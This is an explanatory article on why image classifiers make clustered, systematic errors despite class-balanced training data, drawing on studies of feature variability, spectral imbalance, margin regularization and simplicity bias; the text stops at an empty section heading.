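# Why classifiers make systematic errors on well-distributed training data, and how those errors are explained

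## What is well-distributed training data, and when is an error systematic?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a sentence to a language or a photograph to a species of tree. Engineers build one by collecting examples, labeling each with the correct answer, and running a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels. The trained model still makes mistakes, and they often cluster on particular kinds of input. For example, a classifier that is right 95% of the time overall may be wrong on most photographs of animals in snow, and a new model trained from scratch on the same data may get the same photographs wrong.

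Researchers have found that errors bunch together even in models whose training data held equal numbers of every class, or of every group the researchers had thought to count. This is puzzling because the obvious explanation for bunching is lopsided data, with too few snowy pictures or too few pictures of one species. How puzzling it is depends on what "well distributed" and "systematic" mean, and researchers use both terms in several senses.

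### How a classifier reaches an answer

Developers divide their labelled examples in two. The model learns from the training data, while the test data stay aside until the end, to show how it performs on inputs that played no part in training. Most of the classifiers at issue here are neural networks, and Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, describe the usual design as an encoder followed by a final layer. The encoder turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), its embedding. The final layer holds one list of weights, w_y, for each class y. Multiplying the weights by the embedding, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a score for that class:

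f(x, y) = w_y · φ(x)

The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. A wrong prediction can come from the encoder or from the weights. The encoder may give a fox and a dog nearly the same embedding, or the embeddings may be well separated but the weights may put the boundary in the wrong place.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, and a single figure for the whole test set can hide differences between classes. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives an example with three species of iris, using a confusion matrix, which is a table of true species against predicted species. The model classifies 338 of 392 flowers correctly, or 86%. Its accuracy is 92% for Versicolor, 88% for Setosa and 79% for Virginica, and it labelled 27 of the 29 misclassified Virginica flowers as Versicolor. The class accuracy gap, which some papers call unfairness, is the difference in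 accuracy between well and badly recognised classes, here 13 percentage points. It can also be calculated for groups that cut across the classes, such as photographs from households in one income band.

### Four meanings of "well distributed"

"Well-distributed" most often means class-balanced, with the same or nearly the same number of examples for every class. Google counts 517 examples of one class against 483 of the other as balanced, and a million against ten as clearly imbalanced. Balance can help a classifier recognize rare classes. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026), which covers wildlife photographs from Kenya, training on unequal counts generally raised accuracy for the common species and lowered it for the rare ones, mostly by about 5 to 10%.

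Equal class counts leave everything else about the examples open. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, offer a way to see what else can go wrong. They treat an input as a set of core features, which make it a member of its class, plus attributes such as the background, which do not. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of class y, given an input with core features c and attribute a, into three factors:

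P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

The factor in c is the evidence a classifier should use. P(y) is the frequency of the class, which unequal class counts distort. The factor in a compares how often the attribute occurs with this class to how often it occurs overall. If the attribute, such as the background, is unrelated to the class, this factor equals 1 and has no effect. Otherwise, a model fitted to the data gains accuracy by treating the attribute as evidence.

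Suppose a training set holds 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, with 1,000 of the photographs taken indoors and 1,000 outdoors. Both totals balance, but if 900 of the cats are indoors and 900 of the dogs are outdoors, a rule that looks only at the background is right on 90% of the training data. This link between animal and background is a spurious correlation. Statisticians use the term for any correlation between two variables that have no causal connection. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Researchers on classifiers use the term somewhat differently. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as an association between a class label and an attribute that does not really predict it, and Yang and colleagues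 add that the association holds in training and fails in testing. For classifiers, the working definition is a link between the label and an attribute that does not define the class, even if the link is causal. Camels live in deserts for a reason, but a desert background is not part of what defines a camel.

"Well distributed" can also mean that groups are equal in size, that group and label are unrelated, or that the training data cover every condition in which the model will be used. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) calls a list of such conditions, fixed in advance, the operational design domain. If no training image shows snow, the snow factor in the equation above is zero divided by zero and cannot be estimated from the data.

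Each of these properties can fail while the other three hold. Yang and colleagues sorted twelve real datasets by their faults, and six of them have exactly one:

| Meaning of "well distributed" | What to count | Datasets in which only this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equal class counts | Examples per class | MIMICNotes (predicting death from clinical notes) |
| Equal group counts | Examples per group | MultiNLI (how one sentence bears on another), MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) |
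| No link between group and label | Examples per combination of group and class | MetaShift (cats and dogs) |
| Coverage of conditions in use | Conditions with no training examples | ImageNetBG (objects on changed backgrounds), Living17 (unseen subtypes of animals) |

The other six datasets combine two or three of the faults.

Balancing groups is harder than balancing classes. Group-balanced data has the same number of examples for every labelled group and ideally the same mix of classes in each, though matching the classes is often impossible. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2023) did both with FairFace, a set of face photographs. They equalised the number of pictures for each annotated race and matched the distribution of ages, which were the classes in their task. With Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world,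 they equalised the four income bands but could not match the classes, because some of the 552 combinations of income band and object (138 kinds) had too few pictures. Income and label may therefore still be correlated in their Dollar Street data, even though the groups are the same size.

A statement that a dataset is balanced is incomplete unless it names the attributes that were balanced. Each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations. Ten classes and ten yes-or-no attributes give 10,240 combinations, and a hundred examples of each would take over a million images. Developers stop counting long before that point, and they can't check balance on an attribute that nobody recorded. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) paired every label equally with men and women, but their models still tied labels to gender, perhaps through unlabelled details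 such as children in the picture.

### When errors form a slice

Suppose a classifier reaches 95% accuracy on 10,000 test images, and so makes 500 errors. Suppose also that 200 of the images show animals in snow, and that the classifier gets only 40% of these right. The snowy images are 2% of the test set but account for 120 of the errors, or 24%. The other 9,800 images account for 380 errors, a rate of 3.9%. This difference isn't visible in the overall accuracy, which would rise only to about 96% if the error rate on snowy images fell to 3.9%.

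The snowy images are an error slice, which is a set of inputs that share a property and on which the model does clearly worse than elsewhere. *Domino* (2022), a paper on finding such sets automatically, defines "clearly worse" to mean that average performance is lower inside the slice than outside it by more than a margin ε, which depends on the application. A slice must also correspond to something an expert in the field would recognise. Slices can overlap, so a photograph taken in snow at night may belong to two.

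Whether a model does worse on a slice than elsewhere depends on what "elsewhere" includes. *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (2024) compares a slice with the whole of its own class, for instance waterbirds on land with all waterbirds. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) compares images of one class that have the attribute with images of the same class that lack it. Comparing within a class helps avoid mistaking a weakness on the whole class for an effect of the attribute. If nearly all the snowy photographs showed foxes, and the model were poor at foxes in any weather, a comparison with the full test set would wrongly suggest that snow caused the errors.

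An error slice is defined by accuracy, so a model can have one without using the shared property in its predictions. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 415 papers on bias in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* and concluded that researchers regularly confuse uneven accuracy with predictions that depend on the group. They built artificial data in which each occurs without the other. In one experiment, the classifier was right on 100% of one group and 65% of the other, although it ignored group membership and gave each answer equally often in both. In another, it was right on 86% of each group but gave the positive answer to 36% of one and 65% of the other. Comparing accuracy between groups is therefore not enough to show whether a model relies on an attribute.

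### Chance, ambiguity and systematic error

Random errors can also cluster. If a model has 95% accuracy, about 8% of random samples of 20 images from the 10,000 will contain three or more errors. An analyst who looks through a hundred such samples should expect seven or eight that seem to show a weakness, and somebody will be able to think of an explanation for most of them. But the model made 120 errors on the 200 snowy images, far more than the 10 or so, give or take 3, that chance would produce at the overall error rate.

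In their study of gender, Wang and colleagues measured how much random errors could account for. They randomly flipped correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as the trained model's predictions, then measured how well another network could infer a person's gender from the altered labels. If the network could infer gender better from the trained model's outputs, random mistakes could not explain the difference.

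The way an analyst picks images can also create a false slice. If a search program groups images because the model got them wrong, accuracy on that group will necessarily be low. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites a warning from earlier work that models that do badly on such a group often do not do badly on all inputs with the property that supposedly unites it. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that some slices found by search reflect noise, and it prioritizes those whose members the model mistakes for the same wrong class. The decisive check is to collect new snowy images, including ones the model gets right.

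Some errors are unavoidable for any model. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that 70% of pictures like it show a fox and 30% show a dog. The best possible answer is "fox", which will be wrong 30% of the time. Such errors may share a describable property, such as blur, darkness or distance, which makes them easy to confuse with a fault in the model. To separate the two kinds of error, *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* subtracts a baseline's error from the classifier's error on the same subgroup, and counts an error as systematic only where the classifier fails and the baseline does well. This test is sensible, but it is inconclusive when both fail, because the images may be ambiguous or the classifier and baseline may share a fault.

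*Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* compares models trained on images that met different minimum levels of agreement about the label, from 66% to unanimity. Models trained at the lower thresholds did better, with the largest gains on difficult test images. A lower threshold also admits more images, so quantity may explain part of the gain. Still, some errors that seemed to result from ambiguous images evidently depended on the choice of training data.

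A systematic error, unlike one caused by chance or ambiguity, recurs on inputs that share a describable property, across fresh samples and retrained models. In *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2022) regard errors from inherent noise as "relatively benign" but consider systematic errors far more serious, because these make a model unreliable under particular conditions. They add that developers who know those conditions can act on them, for example by adding training data. In their toy example, a model answers five questions about pictures and fails on both that contain "how" and "many", which hints at trouble with counting. The word "ducks" occurs in four of the questions, two answered correctly and two not, so it does not help explain the failures. Five questions could mislead, so a real analysis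 would need many more.

### Where to look for the cause

Systematic errors on data with balanced counts have four candidate causes. First, classes can differ in variety, so the same number of examples covers a uniform class better than a diverse one. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that Zhu and colleagues treat as class-balanced, a standard network's accuracy ranges from 100% on its best class to 16% on its worst. Second, training can favour what is easy to learn, and Bell and Sagun found that this can widen the performance gap between groups of equal size. Third, attributes that nobody counted can be scarce or tied to the label, even when the counts are balanced. Fourth, labels can be wrong or class definitions can overlap, in which case the model learns from contradictory examples and the test may count a defensible answer as an error.

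These causes can act together. Snowy photographs might be more varied than the rest and slower to learn, annotators might mislabel more of them, and the dataset might not record the weather. Correcting the labels would then reduce the errors on snowy photographs without eliminating them, because bad labels caused only some.

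## Why are some classes recognised far worse when all have equally many examples?

Whole classes are the simplest place to look for systematic errors, since the examples are already labelled and counted by class. In *Classes Are Not Equal*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of each class on eight image datasets. The two main ones are ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, each with exactly 500 training images and 100 test images. They trained ResNets, which build embeddings from small local patterns, and ViT-B, a vision transformer, which relates patches from across the whole picture. To summarise a thousand accuracies, they ranked the classes by one reference network's results and divided the ranking into equal thirds, labelled easy, medium and hard.

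| Accuracy in % | Easy | Medium | Hard | All classes | Best class | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 93.1 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 77.8 | 100 | 16 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 94.1 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 79.4 | 100 | 16 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 95.4 | 86.6 | 68.9 | 83.6 | 100 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 89.8 | 81.4 | 68.5 | 79.8 | 98 | 51 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 92.2 | 83.2 | 70.1 | 81.7 | 98 | 57 |

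ResNet-50 recognised every ostrich in the ImageNet test images but only 16% of the screens, partly because each ImageNet photograph has only one label even when it shows several objects. ViT-B, a stronger network, is nearly six points more accurate than ResNet-50 overall and 9.5 points more accurate on the hard classes, but it is still 26.5 points less accurate on those classes than on the easy ones. On CIFAR-100, where every class has exactly the same number of examples, the gap between easy and hard classes is 21 to 22 points.

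Smaller datasets mostly show the same pattern. Food-101 has 750 training and 250 test images for each dish, and a ResNet-50 recognised its best dish 98.4% of the time and its worst 55.2%. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet did not help the worst dish, which scored 48.4%, but it raised the worst breed in a set of pet photographs from 16% to 56%. The lowest class score from any trained network, under 5%, was on a flower dataset, but its classes hold between 40 and 258 images each, so unequal counts may be to blame.

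Zhu and colleagues report accuracy for each class of CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. Their standard network got 91.4% of automobiles right, 87.1% of trucks and 85.5% of ships, but only 70.5% of dogs, 70.1% of birds and 62.5% of cats. They trained it on a tenth of the available images, or about 500 per class, because training on the full set brings accuracy close to its ceiling and leaves little variation between classes. So the gap depends on how much data there is as well as on how evenly it is divided, and 500 images are too few for cats even though they are nearly enough for automobiles.

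### Evidence from newer models

Cui and colleagues' measurements cover fairly old networks. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues repeated them on encoders that were first trained on other data or other tasks, then on ImageNet. One of these, a vision transformer first trained to fill in hidden parts of images, reached 94.5% on easy classes and 62.7% on hard ones. Another began as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and reached 91.4% and 57.0%. These gaps of 32 and 34 points are similar to ResNet-50's.

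Overall accuracy has risen further since. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 89.1% on ImageNet for SigLIP 2, a more recent model trained on images with text. This average does not show how the errors are divided among classes, and accuracy could still differ widely between them. If every error fell in the hardest third of the classes, accuracy there would be 67%.

Some recent evidence comes from related tasks. *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025) examines object detection, in which a model must both find and name each animal in an underwater photograph. With equal numbers of training labels, scallops scored 27 points below the next-worst species on a standard detection measure, and the model missed 76% of them, mostly by treating them as background. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tests the labelling of image regions from unfamiliar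 angles. Beds, coat racks, guitar stands and sinks had the largest losses across all the models, including DINOv3 and CLIP. This result bears on the question only indirectly, because a change of viewpoint poses a different difficulty from a class-balanced test.

Cui and colleagues also tested CLIP without training it on ImageNet, by having it match each photograph to one of the 1,000 class names. Its accuracy varied even more, from 0% on the worst class to 100% on the best. This is weaker evidence, because nobody balanced CLIP's training data over ImageNet's classes. Cui and colleagues note that OpenAI considered balance when collecting the data, but give no counts per class. A class at 0% may have been rare in the captions or may have gone by another name there. They also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to classify CIFAR-100, and its accuracy ranged from 11% to 99% across the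 classes. The same doubt applies to that result.

### How much of the gap is luck?

ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so the screen class's score of 16% means 8 correct answers. Another 50 photographs of screens would give a somewhat different count, and a 95% confidence interval for the class's true accuracy runs from about 8% to 29%. The ostrich class scored 100%, but its true accuracy could be 93%. The class that comes last out of 1,000 does so partly because it is hard and partly because it had bad luck with its 50 images, so new photographs would probably raise its score.

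Luck widens the measured gap between classes but is far too small to create it. If ResNet-50 had the same true accuracy, 77.8%, on every class, the accuracies measured on 50 images per class would still scatter by about 6 points either side. The unluckiest of the 1,000 classes would score in the high fifties, and ranking the classes into thirds would show about 84% for the "easy" third and 71% for the "hard" third. The real figures are 16% for the worst class, 93% for the easy third and 59% for the hard third.

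Agreement between networks is better evidence than any single low score. Cui and colleagues sorted the ImageNet classes by ResNet-50's results, and ViT-B also did badly on the third where ResNet-50 did worst. An accident in one training run would not carry over to a network of a different design. But both networks were tested on the same 50 images per class, so an unlucky selection of images would lower both scores. CIFAR-100 and Food-101 have more test images per class, which reduces this concern.

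Networks also agree only partly on which classes are hard. Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, compared 11 networks on ImageNet, two at a time. On average, 31% of the classes differed by more than 100 places in the two networks' rankings. Some of this difference arises because most classes have similar accuracies, so two or three images can move a class many places. But some of it must come from the networks themselves, which means that a class's difficulty depends partly on its photographs and partly on the encoder that processes them.

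### Final layer or encoder?

Cui and colleagues tried to tell whether the low accuracy of hard classes comes from their final-layer weights or from their embeddings.

The first test compared the lengths of the classes' weight vectors, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. On unbalanced data, frequent classes are known to end up with longer vectors, which inflate their scores, and rebalancing the final layer helps the rare classes. On ImageNet the lengths were nearly equal, so they explain little of the gap between classes.

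Cui and colleagues next compared the angles between the weights of different classes. Hard classes mostly had larger angles to the other classes than easy ones did, although one would expect their weights to point in nearly the same direction as those of the classes they are confused with. (Zhu and colleagues cite this result the wrong way round.) Cui and colleagues suggest that training pushes the weights of two classes apart when the classifier keeps confusing them, but that this helps little if their embeddings still overlap.

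Two further experiments did not use a learned final layer. In the first, Cui and colleagues discarded the layer and classified each test image by a majority vote among the 20 training images with the nearest embeddings. In the second, they fixed the layer before training, with class weights of equal length and at equal angles to one another, and trained only the encoder. Large gaps between classes remained both times.

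These results are good evidence that the final layer is not the main cause, but they do not show that a better encoder could separate the classes. If two classes look alike in the photographs, or their definitions overlap, every encoder will give them overlapping embeddings.

Cui and colleagues also examined where the model's mistaken guesses go. A classifier converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1 for each image. For one class, let G_p be the total probability that the model assigns to it over its own training images, and G_n the total over the images of all other classes. Training reduces a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, and the slope of this loss with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability minus the correct one, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. When training has converged, the slopes add up to zero over the whole training set,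 and so

G_n + G_p = number of training images in the class

The equation is exact if the final layer includes an adjustable constant for each class and nothing else enters the loss. For example, if a class has 1,000 images and the probabilities the model assigns to that class on other classes' images add up to 150, then the probabilities it assigns to the class on the class's own images can add up to only 850, an average of 85%.

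On ImageNet, G_n rose with the difficulty of the class. The model showed little bias on images of easy classes, but on images of hard classes it was clearly biased towards other hard classes. On unbalanced data, some classes also attract many wrong guesses, but these are the frequent classes, and they stay accurate because the right-hand side of the equation is large for them.

Cui and colleagues conclude that wrong guesses overwhelm the learning of hard classes. The equation alone can't establish that order of events, because it describes how the totals must add up after training. Embeddings that overlap for any reason would satisfy it equally well.

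### Why a more varied class loses more

Using a trained ResNet-50, Cui and colleagues calculated feature variability, the spread of each class's embeddings around their mean, and found that it increased from the easiest ImageNet classes to the hardest. This may be because the photographs in hard classes are more varied. Ostriches, macaws and trilobites usually appear in simple scenes, whereas "velvet" includes bags, people's clothes and clothes for pets. A thousand photographs therefore capture less of the variety in velvet than in ostriches, and some of the velvet photographs closely resemble photographs from other classes.

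Differences in variability alone can produce unequal accuracy. Suppose each embedding is a single number and two classes are equally frequent. Class A follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class B follows one with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. If the classifier puts its boundary at the midpoint between the means, 2, it gets 2.3% of A and 15.9% of B wrong, because the boundary is two standard deviations from A's mean but only one from B's.

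The total number of errors is lowest when the boundary is where the two curves cross, near 1.66, rather than at the midpoint. The error rates are then 4.8% for A and 12.1% for B. More data wouldn't improve this boundary, because it is already calculated from the full distributions of both classes. The remaining difference in error rates comes from the shapes of the two distributions.

The example also shows that wrong guesses towards a class cannot fully explain its errors. With only two classes of equal size, the equation for G_n and G_p implies that both have the same average probability of the right answer. Their error rates still differ by a factor of 2.5, so average probability is an imperfect stand-in for accuracy.

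Kaushik and colleagues extend this reasoning to embeddings with many dimensions. In their model two classes have means θ* and −θ*, and the classifier decides by the sign of x · θ̂, where θ̂ is the direction it has learned. The error rate on class y is then

error(y) = Q( (θ̂ · θ*) / √(θ̂ᵀ Σ_y θ̂) )

Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and Σ_y is the covariance matrix of the class's embeddings, a table of how their entries vary together. The numerator measures how far the class mean lies on the correct side of the boundary, and is the same for both classes. The denominator is the class's standard deviation in the direction the classifier uses. In the invented example with the midpoint boundary, the ratio is 2/1 for A and 2/2 for B, which gives the error rates of 2.3% and 15.9%.

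The eigenvalues of a class's covariance matrix, called its spectrum, are the variances of the class along its main directions. Spectral imbalance means that the classes have different spectra. Kaushik and colleagues worked out how these differences affect a classifier that learns θ̂ from equally many examples of each class, and checked their predictions against simulations.

Multiplying all of one class's eigenvalues by a growing factor made accuracy much worse for that class and somewhat worse for the other, because the noisier examples degraded the direction that both depend on. A second setting varied how many of one class's eigenvalues were large. The accuracy gap was smallest when the two classes had the same mixture of large and small eigenvalues, but both classes were most accurate when one of them had only small eigenvalues, so a smaller gap does not always mean a better classifier.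 The directions in which a class varies also matter. In a third setting, moving the class means further apart along certain directions helped the class with little variance in those directions sooner than it helped the other.

Their 11 real networks broadly fit the theory. Classes with larger eigenvalues had lower accuracy on ImageNet, and the strongest correlation for each network averaged −0.69. They also fitted each spectrum to a curve of the form λ_i = a·i^(−b), where i is the eigenvalue's rank. The curve's overall height, a, correlated with accuracy at −0.68, while its rate of decline, b, had no strong relationship with accuracy. A correlation of −0.68 accounts for a little under half of the variation between classes, leaving more than half to other causes. The correlation may also be inflated, because the spectra and accuracies came from the same 50 images per class, and a few unusual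 photographs will both increase the variance and cause errors.

Another of their tests is more convincing because it compares each class with itself across two networks. For each ordered pair of networks, they selected the classes with a smaller a in the first network than in the second. If spread matters, the first network should do relatively well on those classes. It did so at the 95% confidence level for 98 of 110 pairs, with spectra from the training images and accuracies from the test images. The photographs and labels of a class are the same for both networks, so they can't explain the difference.

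An encoder may spread a class out because its photographs are varied or because it never learned what they have in common, so it is hard to tell whether the spread causes poor recognition or results from it. Zhu and colleagues tracked the embeddings of a ResNet-50 during ordinary training on ImageNet and found that the difference in spread between easy and hard classes widened steadily, so training produces at least part of the variability.

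### A bound that depends on variability

Zhu and colleagues went on to derive an upper limit on the error rate in which each class's variability appears. It relies on the idea of a margin, which is the score of the right class minus the highest score among the wrong ones. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a large one means that a small change in the embedding won't reverse it. Let γ_k be the margin that training demands for class k. With high probability,

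true error ≤ (1/ln 2) × training loss at these margins + (4√2 Λ K / √N) × √( Σ_k (‖μ_k‖² + s_k²) / γ_k² ) + remainder

K is the number of classes, N is the number of training examples, and Λ is the maximum length allowed for the weights. μ_k is the mean embedding of class k, and s_k² is the average squared distance of its embeddings from that mean. The remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

The relevant term here is the middle one, which grows with the spread of each class and shrinks as the margins grow. Making every margin huge would raise the training loss, so Zhu and colleagues fix the average margin and ask how best to divide it among the classes. With α_k = ‖μ_k‖² + s_k², they minimise the sum of α_k/γ_k² while keeping the sum of the γ_k fixed. At the best division, moving a little margin from one class to another brings no gain, so 2α_k/γ_k³ must be equal for all classes. This makes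 γ_k proportional to the cube root of α_k.

If two classes have α = 1 and α = 8, their margins should be in the ratio 1 to 2. With a total margin of 3, equal margins give 1/1.5² + 8/1.5² = 4, whereas margins of 1 and 2 give 1/1² + 8/2² = 3.

An upper bound of this sort is weak evidence about causes, because the true error may be far below it for both varied and uniform classes. The bound is even less informative on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million images. There, the middle term is at least 79 for any margins the network could actually reach, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The formula is more useful for choosing margins.

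Even as a recipe, it adjusts the margins only slightly for variability. Zhu and colleagues report that on ImageNet the spread of a class averages about a third of the length of its mean embedding, so s_k² makes up roughly a tenth of α_k. A class with twice the typical spread and the same mean would receive a margin only 9% larger. In models such as CLIP, which scale every embedding to length 1, α_k equals 1 for every class, so the recipe gives equal margins. Zhu and colleagues restore the differences by measuring these embeddings with another norm, which is not directly related to spread.

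### Moving the boundary or tightening the class

The training method based on this analysis has two parts. The first applies the class-specific margins by dividing an image's scores by the γ of its true class before calculating the loss. The second penalises pairs of images from the same class if their embeddings are further apart than a limit set by the average spread over all classes.

On CIFAR-10 the method raised accuracy from 62.5% to 71.6% on cats, from 70.1% to 78.3% on birds and from 70.5% to 77.3% on dogs, but by less than a percentage point on automobiles. Errors fell by about a quarter on cats and about a twelfth on automobiles, so the difference is not only because the easy classes had little left to gain.

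Re-weighting, the older remedy, makes mistakes on chosen classes count for more during training. Engineers normally use it to protect rare classes, but Cui and colleagues applied it to hard ones, setting the weights from the model's average probability for the right answer. The table compares the better of their two versions with the method of Zhu and colleagues, each against its own baseline.

| Change in percentage points | Easy | Medium | Hard | All classes |
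|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-weighting: ImageNet, ResNet-50 | −1.4 | −1.3 | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| Re-weighting: CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Margins and penalty: ImageNet, ResNet-50 | +1.4 | +2.8 | +3.3 | +2.5 |
| Margins and penalty: CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | +1.4 | +2.8 | +5.2 | +3.0 |

The invented example helps explain the contrast. Counting every mistake on class B twice moves the best boundary from 1.66 to 1.33, where the error rate is 9.1% for both classes. This closes the gap, but it nearly doubles A's error rate and raises the average from 8.5% to 9.1%. If we instead reduce B's standard deviation from 2 to 1.5 without re-weighting, the best boundary gives error rates of 4.0% for A and 6.7% for B, both lower than in the original example. The comparison is loose because re-weighting a deep network also changes its encoder, but the measured results follow the same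 pattern.

Better encoders had a similar effect in Cui and colleagues' own experiments. Pretraining ViT-B to fill in hidden parts of images raised its accuracy by 4.1 points on hard ImageNet classes and 1.1 points on easy ones. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, also helped hard classes more. However, pretraining removed a larger share of the errors on easy classes (19%) than on hard ones (12%). Whether such a method makes a classifier "fairer" therefore depends on whether one measures the gain in accuracy or the share of errors removed.

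The margin method's gains were measured against a relatively low baseline. The method raised the accuracy of the ResNet-50 that Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch on ImageNet from 71.7% to 74.2% overall, and from 52.6% to 55.9% on hard classes. Cui and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50, trained with different settings, had reached 77.8% and 59.4%. General training settings can evidently matter more than a method designed to narrow the gap between classes, although the margin method still added about 3 points on hard classes when Zhu and colleagues combined it with stronger data augmentation on another network.

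In their component tests on CIFAR-100, giving every class the same margin left accuracy on hard classes practically unchanged, at 56.5% against a baseline of 56.7%. Class-specific margins alone raised it to 60.4%, so the benefit must come from varying the margin between classes. The penalty on spread is a more direct test of whether variability causes errors, since it acts on the embeddings themselves. Used alone, it raised accuracy on hard classes by 2.1 points, to 58.8%, and on easy ones by 0.9. This supports variability as one cause of the gap between easy and hard classes, but most of the 28-point gap remained.

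## Can training neglect a group that has as much data as the others?

The difference in spread between easy and hard classes grew during training, so training may produce some of the inequality. If so, a classifier could do badly on a group even if that group has as many examples as the others and the same mix of classes.

### How simplicity bias could harm a group

Training lowers the loss in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Simple patterns that hold for many examples lower the loss fastest, so networks tend to learn them first and keep relying on them. This tendency is called simplicity bias. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learns a familiar phrase. The phrase helps the model predict the next word, which lowers the loss even if the model has learned none of the reasoning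 that would also predict that word.

Researchers often study simplicity bias as a source of shortcuts, as when a network learns to recognise grass instead of cows. Bell and Sagun investigate a different problem, which can arise without any link between group and label. Suppose a straight line separates the two classes in group A, while only a winding curve separates them in group B. Each group has 1,000 examples, and one network must learn both. At first, most of the improvement comes from learning the straight line, so the encoder develops features that suit group A. Later, when most of the remaining loss comes from group B, the network may use those features to fit B's training examples one by one and never learn the curve. It would then fail on new examples from B, whereas a network trained on B alone would have had only the curve to learn.

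This sequence of events is a hypothesis. If it is correct, training on both groups should widen the gap between them, and Bell and Sagun tested whether it does.

### Measuring the gap apart and together

Their method compares three models of the same design. Two of them train on one group each, and the third trains on both groups. Write acc(A | B) for the test accuracy on group A of a model trained on group B. Then

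estimated disparity = acc(A | A) − acc(B | B)

observed disparity = acc(A | A and B) − acc(B | A and B)

k = observed disparity / estimated disparity

The estimated disparity shows how much harder group B is than group A for this kind of model when each group is trained separately. The factor k is the joint model's accuracy gap divided by this disparity. A k above 1 means difficulty amplification, and a k below 1 means that joint training narrowed the gap. For example, if separate models reach 90% on A and 84% on B, and a joint model reaches 89% and 80%, the gap grows from 6 points to 9, so k is 9/6, or 1.5.

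The factor k does not show whether either group lost accuracy. If the joint model had reached 93% and 84%, k would also be 1.5, although group A would have gained 3 points and group B would have lost none. The factor is also unstable when the estimated disparity is small. If the accuracies were 85% and 84% with separate models and 86% and 83% with a joint model, k would be 3, although the gap would have grown by only 2 points.

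### Which classes are difficult depends on the model

Bell and Sagun first measured how well a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, could tell apart each pair of the 20 broad categories in CIFAR-100. It separated flowers from aquatic mammals almost perfectly but was much worse at separating insects from other invertebrates. They repeated the measurement with other models, ranging from a support vector machine, an older method without layers, to networks that classify embeddings from large pretrained encoders. The rankings of the pairs by difficulty always correlated positively, but only weakly for some models.

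For each pair of categories, they also checked whether the distance between the two average images predicted the models' accuracy. Distance explained only about 6% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.058). For some pairs, such as outdoor scenes and outdoor objects, greater distance was associated with lower accuracy. An average of hundreds of photographs retains little of the shapes in them, so this result rules out only one crude measure of difficulty. Feature variability predicts class accuracy far better, but calculating it requires a trained network.

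### Joining an easy pair to a hard one

To test amplification under controlled conditions, Bell and Sagun combined two groups, each made up of two categories, into one task with two possible answers. The easy group was flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard group was medium-sized mammals and carnivores. Each answer covered one category from each group. The groups were the same size and had the same mix of answers, so knowing the group didn't help predict the answer.

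The ResNet-18 learned the easy group's training images sooner, but eventually it classified every training image in both groups correctly. What it learned from the hard group carried over less well to new images, so its test accuracy on that group stayed lower. The gap in test accuracy peaked after a few steps, then fell a little and levelled off above the estimated disparity. Most of the excess came from lower accuracy on the hard group rather than higher accuracy on the easy group.

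Two other datasets gave similar results. For clothing pictures, the easy pair was trousers and sneakers, and the hard pair was T-shirts and shirts. For handwritten letters, the easy pair was Q and X, and the hard pair was I and L. For the letters, the gap fell below the estimated disparity partway through training and ended only slightly above it.

To estimate k more generally, Bell and Sagun built 30 such tasks and regressed the observed disparity on the estimated one. The regression also included how well the network separated the other combinations of categories, such as flowers and medium-sized mammals, because joining two pairs creates confusions that neither pair has alone. The factor k was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a small early image network. At a k of 1.19, an estimated gap of 10 points becomes an observed gap of about 12.

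If the margins are standard errors, as they are in Bell and Sagun's plots of k, ResNet-18's factor is only 1.6 standard errors above 1, which is weak evidence of amplification by itself. The evidence that the two networks differ is stronger, since their factors are 2.8 standard errors apart. LeNet may narrow the gap only because it does poorly on everything. Across the models, higher average accuracy was correlated with a larger k, so a developer who picks the most accurate model may also get more amplification.

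### Effects of network size and training settings

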